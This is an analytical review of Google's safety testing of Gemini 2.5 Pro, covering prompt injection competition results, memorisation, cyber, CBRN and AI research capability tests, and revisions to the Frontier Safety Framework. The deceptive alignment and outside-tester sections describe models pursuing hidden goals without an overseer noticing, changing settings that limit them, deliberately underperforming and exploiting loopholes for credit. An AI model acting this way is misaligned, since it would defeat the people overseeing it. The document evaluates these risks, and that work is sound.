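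Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest attack success rate of the 13 models in a later competition on indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. An attack generally counted as a success only if it made the model do something harmful and keep this from the user. Attacks on Pro succeeded 8.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which had the lowest rate. At least one attack on Pro succeeded in every scenario.

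The 8.5% isn't evidence that Pro had become safer since Google's tests, because it counts every attempt, including beginners' failures, while Google measured only the best attack that each method found. The competition's ranking is more informative than its rates, but several rivals, including the Claude 4.5 models and OpenAI's GPT-5, were newer than Pro. Pro's overall rate was also raised considerably by tasks in which the model operates a computer through its screen, where 16.2% of attempts succeeded. Without those tasks, Pro would still have ranked last, but by much less. The attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly what action they had to cause. Real attackers usually would not have these advantages, so Dziemian and colleagues treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

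They also replayed 2,679 attacks that had succeeded against at least one model. These worked on 2.5 Pro 45% of the time and on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, 16% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro is probably more resistant, but the comparison favours it because some of the attacks were chosen for having worked on 2.5 Pro and none were developed against Gemini 3 Pro. Google's own experience with reused attacks is a reason to doubt the size of the gap.

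### Memorised text

Language models can reproduce passages from their training data, including copyrighted or private text. To measure this, Google took more than 700,000 documents from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens from each and checked whether it continued with the next 50. A continuation counted as exact if every token matched, and as approximate if it differed by no more than 10%.

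The 2.0 and 2.5 models memorised much less than Google's earlier models, and a larger share of the text they did reproduce was approximate. Google ran the memorised passages through a tool that detects personal information and found none, which is more reassuring because the tool is deliberately oversensitive. But the test looks only for close copies, so it would miss a model revealing someone's address in its own words or in reply to a different prompt.

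Google also tried a known attack that uses long runs of repeated tokens to make a model stray from its task and sometimes emit training data. Across 3,750 prompts, the 2.5 models strayed about 59% of the time, down from 69% for the 2.0 models. About 0.2% of the resulting text matched training data, and the matching text was often standard code or web boilerplate.

### The assurance evaluations

The separate assurance group tested text, image, video and audio inputs. Google reports that the 2.5 models met or beat its release thresholds for child safety. They also broke content policies less often than the 1.5 and 2.0 models on most input types. Violations were more common with images than with other inputs, though still low overall. Images were also a weak point in the development tests.

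Violations were also slightly more common when the model's thinking was visible. Google does not explain why. The thinking may sometimes contain material that the final answer leaves out. If so, a product that shows the thinking needs to filter that text too.

The group also tested for unfair bias by asking the models questions about people in photographs that could not be answered from the image, where the models should decline to guess. The 2.5 models guessed less often than the 1.5 models, but they were more likely to guess about people with lighter skin than about people with darker skin. Refusing more often may protect people with darker skin from stereotyping, but it still means the models treat similar photographs differently because of skin colour. Google gives no rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

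The assurance evaluations should be better evidence than the development tests because their prompts are hidden from the developers. But Google describes their results only in words, and says that changes to the prompts make strict comparisons between model families difficult. For the final version of Flash, Google reports content safety "similar" to that of 2.0 Flash in the assurance evaluations, although the development tests on the same card show more violations on both text and images. False positives in the automated tests could explain the difference, but outsiders cannot check this without the underlying rates.

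## Tests for dangerous capabilities under the Frontier Safety Framework

Google tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro had abilities that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping someone build a weapon or undermining human control. It concluded that Pro had not reached any of the levels that call for special safeguards. Pro's ability to help with cyberattacks did trigger one early warning, and Google responded by testing that ability more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

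### Capability levels and alert thresholds

The tests follow version 2.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), published in February. The framework centers on critical capability levels (CCLs), levels of ability at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless Google adds safeguards. Google defines each CCL by identifying the main ways a model could cause such harm and the minimum abilities it would need. Seven CCLs applied to 2.5 Pro.

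| Domain | Level | What a model at this level could do |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) | Uplift 1 | Give an actor with few resources significant help towards causing mass casualties |
| Cybersecurity | Autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on weakly defended organisations |
| Cybersecurity | Uplift 1 | Cut the cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less, compared with using 2024 AI tools |
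| Machine learning research | Autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research at a competitive cost |
| Machine learning research | Uplift 1 | Speed up AI progress substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate |
| Deceptive alignment | Instrumental Reasoning 1 | Understand its situation and evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control |
| Deceptive alignment | Instrumental Reasoning 2 | Do the same even while its written reasoning is under surveillance |

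Google sets an alert threshold below each CCL. A model that passes the threshold may reach the CCL before the next round of tests, so Google assesses how close the model is to the CCL and draws up a response plan for senior governance bodies to approve. The plan may add tests or safeguards, or stop deployment or further development.

If a model reaches a misuse CCL, Google must also write a safety case, an argument that its safeguards have made the risk acceptably low. Under version 2.0, a governance body had to approve the safety case before general availability. By that wording, a public preview did not need an approved safety case, however many people could use it.

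The alert thresholds give useful warning only if capabilities grow gradually, an assumption Google calls approximate continuity. The gain between two rounds of tests must be smaller than the gap between the alert threshold and the CCL, or a model could pass both at once. Google lowers this risk by running extra tests when it sees or expects unusual progress. But the technical report does not give the threshold values, so outsiders cannot judge how wide the gaps are.

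### Cyberattacks

Google used "capture the flag" challenges, in which the model must break into a simulated computer system and retrieve hidden information. Easy challenges suit a college student, medium ones a graduate student and hard ones an experienced professional. Gemini 2.5 Pro could plan, run commands and write Python scripts.

| Challenges solved by 2.5 Pro | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
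| Older suite | 74 of 76 | 11 of 13 | 1 of 13 |
| Key-skills benchmark | 7 of 8 | 14 of 28 | 6 of 12 |

The Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 models all solved most of the older suite's easier challenges and almost none of its hard ones, so its scores no longer showed much difference between models. The suite is also relevant only to the autonomy level. A model that fails these challenges cannot automate a whole attack, but it could still save a human attacker a lot of time on steps the suite leaves out.

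Google therefore added a benchmark of 48 challenges from an outside vendor. They cover four skills that real attacks require: reconnaissance, building tools, using tools and staying hidden. Pro solved half of the hard challenges, a rate Google called surprisingly high, and passed the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1. Google decided Pro had not reached the CCL because it still struggled with many of the hard challenges, which most resemble real attacks. Google also thought a revised model might reach the CCL within months.

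Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 30 to 50 attempts at each key-skills challenge, while earlier models had 10 to 30. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With a 3% chance per attempt, that is 26% for 10 attempts, 60% for 30 and 78% for 50. A model no more skilled than its predecessor could therefore solve up to three times as many challenges of this difficulty. Google also left five challenges out of the results for Gemini 2.0 Pro. These differences may account for some of the apparent progress since 2.0, but people outside Google can't tell how much without success rates per attempt.

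Counting one success in 50 attempts as a pass makes sense for the warning itself, because attackers can often try again and a false alarm does less harm than a missed warning. But repeated failures on a real network could alert its defenders, so such a pass overstates what the model could reliably do there.

Google ran further tests after the warning and found that no model had reached the CCL. It did not say in the technical report which safeguards it was accelerating.

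### Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks

Google tested Pro's knowledge of biology and chemistry with three sets of multiple-choice questions written by outside organisations. It shuffled the answer options over 100 runs so that a preference for one position, such as the first, would not affect the score. Pro did better than every earlier Gemini model on all three sets, by statistically significant margins.

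Such questions test knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for an attack. A model that scores low is unlikely to be much help to an attacker, but a high score does not show that a model is dangerous, so these tests become less useful as models improve.

Google therefore also asked open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear topics, and experts judged how accurate, complete and useful in practice the answers were. Pro was often detailed and accurate, and some of its answers could have been useful in practice. But it did not consistently help with all the critical steps, and Gemini 2.0 could already provide much of the same information. Google concluded that Pro offered somewhat more help than a web search but had not reached the CCL. It ran no open-ended tests of its own on chemical weapons and left that subject to outside testers.

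This conclusion depends on expert judgement, and Google published no grades or sample answers. Publishing them in full could help an attacker, but a company can report more than Google did. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven AI companies in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It rated the detail of Google's biological and chemical reporting on 2.5 Pro "moderate" and that of Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 "high".

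### AI research

To test whether Pro could speed up AI development, Google used RE-Bench, a public set of seven research tasks that take a skilled person several hours each. One task is to make a training script run faster without changing the resulting model. Google ran five and skipped the two that need internet access, which it does not allow in these tests for security reasons.

RE-Bench measures a solution against two others. If *y* is the model's score, *y*ₛ the score of a poor but working solution that the model receives at the start, and *y*ᵣ the score of a good solution by a human expert, the normalised score is

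(*y* − *y*ₛ) / (*y*ᵣ − *y*ₛ).

A model that doesn't improve on the starting solution gets 0, and one that equals the expert gets 1. If the starting solution scores 10 points, the expert's 50 and the model's 60, the normalised score is 50/40, or 1.25.

Pro had 32 hours for each task, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. On most tasks Google counted only the best run. These runs scored between 50% and 125% as high as the expert solutions, and beat them on two tasks. In one task, Pro had to build a language model without basic operations such as division, which rules out the standard design. It found a workable alternative by borrowing from a less common design in the research literature.

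Pro still fell short of the alert threshold, which Google had set at an average score above human level across the tasks. Because the tasks are short and need little background, Google expected AI systems to match people on them long before they could automate a research programme. That reasoning is sensible, but the threshold turned out to be very high. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports that the model averaged 1.27 in February 2026, up from 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro, which was well above the expert solutions but still below the threshold.

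Google had no dedicated test for the uplift level, which concerns models that speed up AI progress with people still involved. It reasoned that a model below the alert threshold for automation probably could not speed up much of the research process either. In the text of the technical report, Google answers "Likely no" to whether Pro had reached the uplift level, but the summary table omits the "likely" and lists the level as not reached.

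This conclusion is weaker than the others. For cyberattacks, Google accepted that a model may help people a great deal even if it can't do the whole job, and the same could be true of research. Evidence of how much Gemini had sped up Google's own researchers would have been more direct. Google later changed its policy to allow for such evidence.

### Deceptive alignment

Google uses "deceptive alignment" for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. It tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for two abilities that this would require. In stealth challenges, the model had to pursue a hidden goal without raising an overseer's suspicion. In situational awareness challenges, it had to work out facts about its own environment and act on them, for example by changing a setting that limited what it could do. Because Google gave the model these goals, the tests measured its ability to pursue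 them but not whether it would choose to.

The summary table lists 2 of 5 stealth challenges and 2 of 11 situational awareness challenges as solved, but the text gives different counts. In 50 attempts at each challenge, Pro never solved 8 of the 11 situational awareness challenges, so it solved the other three at least once. It succeeded about 44% and 35% of the time on two stealth challenges, similar to human performance, and had what Google calls low rates of success on the other three. If one success were enough to count a challenge as solved, as in the hacking tests, Pro would have solved three situational awareness challenges and perhaps all five stealth challenges. The table evidently uses a stricter rule, which Google does not state. Google's conclusion probably holds under either rule, because the first CCL requires both abilities and Pro failed most of the situational awareness challenges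 on every attempt.

Google ran these tests on 03-25, the first public version of Pro, but applied the result to every version up to the final one. Pro changed twice between March and June, and the technical report gives no deceptive alignment results for the later versions. The March version did so poorly on situational awareness that later versions were unlikely to have exceeded the CCL in under three months, but Google could have stated its conclusion more precisely.

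A model could also fail such tests on purpose. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025) describes checks for deliberate underperformance. Google found none, although the model sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was probably in an artificial environment. The next model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded almost every time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently, but it did badly enough on others that Google still placed it below the alert threshold.

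### The outside testers

Google also paid independent groups to test Pro. They designed their own methods and had several weeks' access to the 05-06 version through Google AI Studio, where they could turn the safety filters down or off. Google's experts then reviewed the results, rated how serious each problem was and noted whether any crossed a CCL. The technical report does not name the groups, though Google named three firms and UK AISI to a journalist in August. No group in this programme tested Flash or the version of Pro that became generally available.

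The findings broadly agree with Google's:

- A group that studied deception and sabotage found Pro about as capable of scheming as other models it had tested, but not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It thought minor harms were possible, such as exploiting loopholes to get credit for a task.
- Cybersecurity testers built simulated company networks with realistic defences. They found Pro capable and markedly better than Gemini 1.5 Pro.
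- Specialists in biology, chemistry and logistics played attackers and tried to get a workable plan from Pro. They received some accurate and detailed information, but the steps were too general to act on.
- Another group found the answers on radiological and nuclear topics accurate but not detailed enough to use. It did not measure how much Pro would help compared with other sources.
- A further group tested for help with radicalisation and attacks on democracy, subjects that Google's own tests did not cover in the same way. The technical report gives no result.

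This is useful support, especially on chemical weapons, but it is not a full independent check. The public can read only Google's summaries, which contain no success rates, and Google's staff decided how serious the problems were.

### New definitions

In September 2025, three months after the technical report, Google published version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) and rewrote most of the levels. Version 3.1 (2026) followed in April and introduced "tracked capability levels", which cover less extreme risks than the CCLs.

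| Level in June 2025 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN Uplift 1 | Requires additional expected harm "at severe scale" | Same, plus a tracked level for "significant" harm |
| Cyber Autonomy 1 | Gone | – |
| Cyber Uplift 1 | Requires additional expected harm "at severe scale" instead of a tenfold cost reduction | Same |
| Machine learning Autonomy 1 | Now "automation": doing all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Same |
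| Machine learning Uplift 1 | Now "acceleration", without the example of doubled progress | Same |
| Instrumental Reasoning 1 | For illustration only | A tracked level |
| Instrumental Reasoning 2 | For illustration only | Gone |

*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explained that the new definitions identify the threats that need the strictest controls. Expected harm is closer to what matters than a cost reduction is, but it is harder to measure because it depends on who the attackers are and what they would do without AI.

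Version 3.0 also requires a governance body to approve the safety case for a model at a CCL before any external release, including previews, rather than only before general availability. Under version 3.1, Google may skip the capability assessment for low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. If a model passes an alert threshold but remains far from the CCL, Google may also respond by changing the threshold. That may be reasonable when a test proves too easy, but outsiders cannot check the decision while the threshold values are secret.

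*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on that version, calls the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness "notably vague" and says it is unclear which tests would show that a model had reached it. It also criticises Google for not explaining how "significant" harm differs from "severe" harm.

### What became of the cyber warning

Google's next two Pro models also passed the cyber alert threshold, and Google judged that neither had reached the CCL. Gemini 3 Pro, in November 2025, solved 11 of the 12 hard key-skills challenges, up from 6 for 2.5 Pro. It had fewer attempts per challenge (75, compared with the 100 Google now listed for 2.5 Pro), but longer runs and more tools, including web search. It solved two of the challenges through unintended shortcuts, but Google's experts thought it could probably have solved them properly.

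Because the old benchmark had few unsolved challenges left, Google relied on 13 new ones that simulate whole multi-stage attacks. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them. That supports Google's conclusion, but a score of zero does not show how close the model came, since it could have failed each attack at the first stage or the last. This "no" also cannot be compared directly with the one in June, because the definition has changed.

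The change of definition had a clearer effect on the CBRN warning. In June 2025, Google predicted that models developed before its next regular tests were unlikely to reach any CCL other than Cyber Uplift. The model card for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which uses more computation for thinking, is dated 1 August, about six weeks later. That model crossed the CBRN alert threshold, and Google could not at first rule out that it had reached the CCL. After further analysis, Google concluded that it had not, which was consistent with the June prediction.

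Gemini 3 Pro then scored better than Deep Think on one set of biology questions and about the same on another, but it did not reach the CBRN alert threshold under the new definition. The change in definition probably explains much of that difference. Google argues that the new definition better reflects real-world harm. It had also begun to use more realistic evidence, such as early results from a randomised trial of whether language models, including 2.5 Pro, help novices with laboratory work.

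In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at cyberattacks than Gemini 3 Pro but still below the critical capability level (CCL), though it gave no challenge scores. The model did considerably worse in Deep Think mode once Google accounted for the extra computation.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) covers the Critical Capability Level for cyber, the strength of the safeguards against misuse, and a trusted-access scheme called Fairwind. Google found that some parts of AI research were becoming automated, but that the whole process had not accelerated significantly.

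Later that month, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, announced a model with "state-of-the-art cybersecurity" abilities. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Google gave it to cyber defenders first. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, a list with entries up to 5 November 2026, has no card for Carbon. Google also applies safeguards below the cyber CCL, so restricted access does not prove that a model has reached that level.
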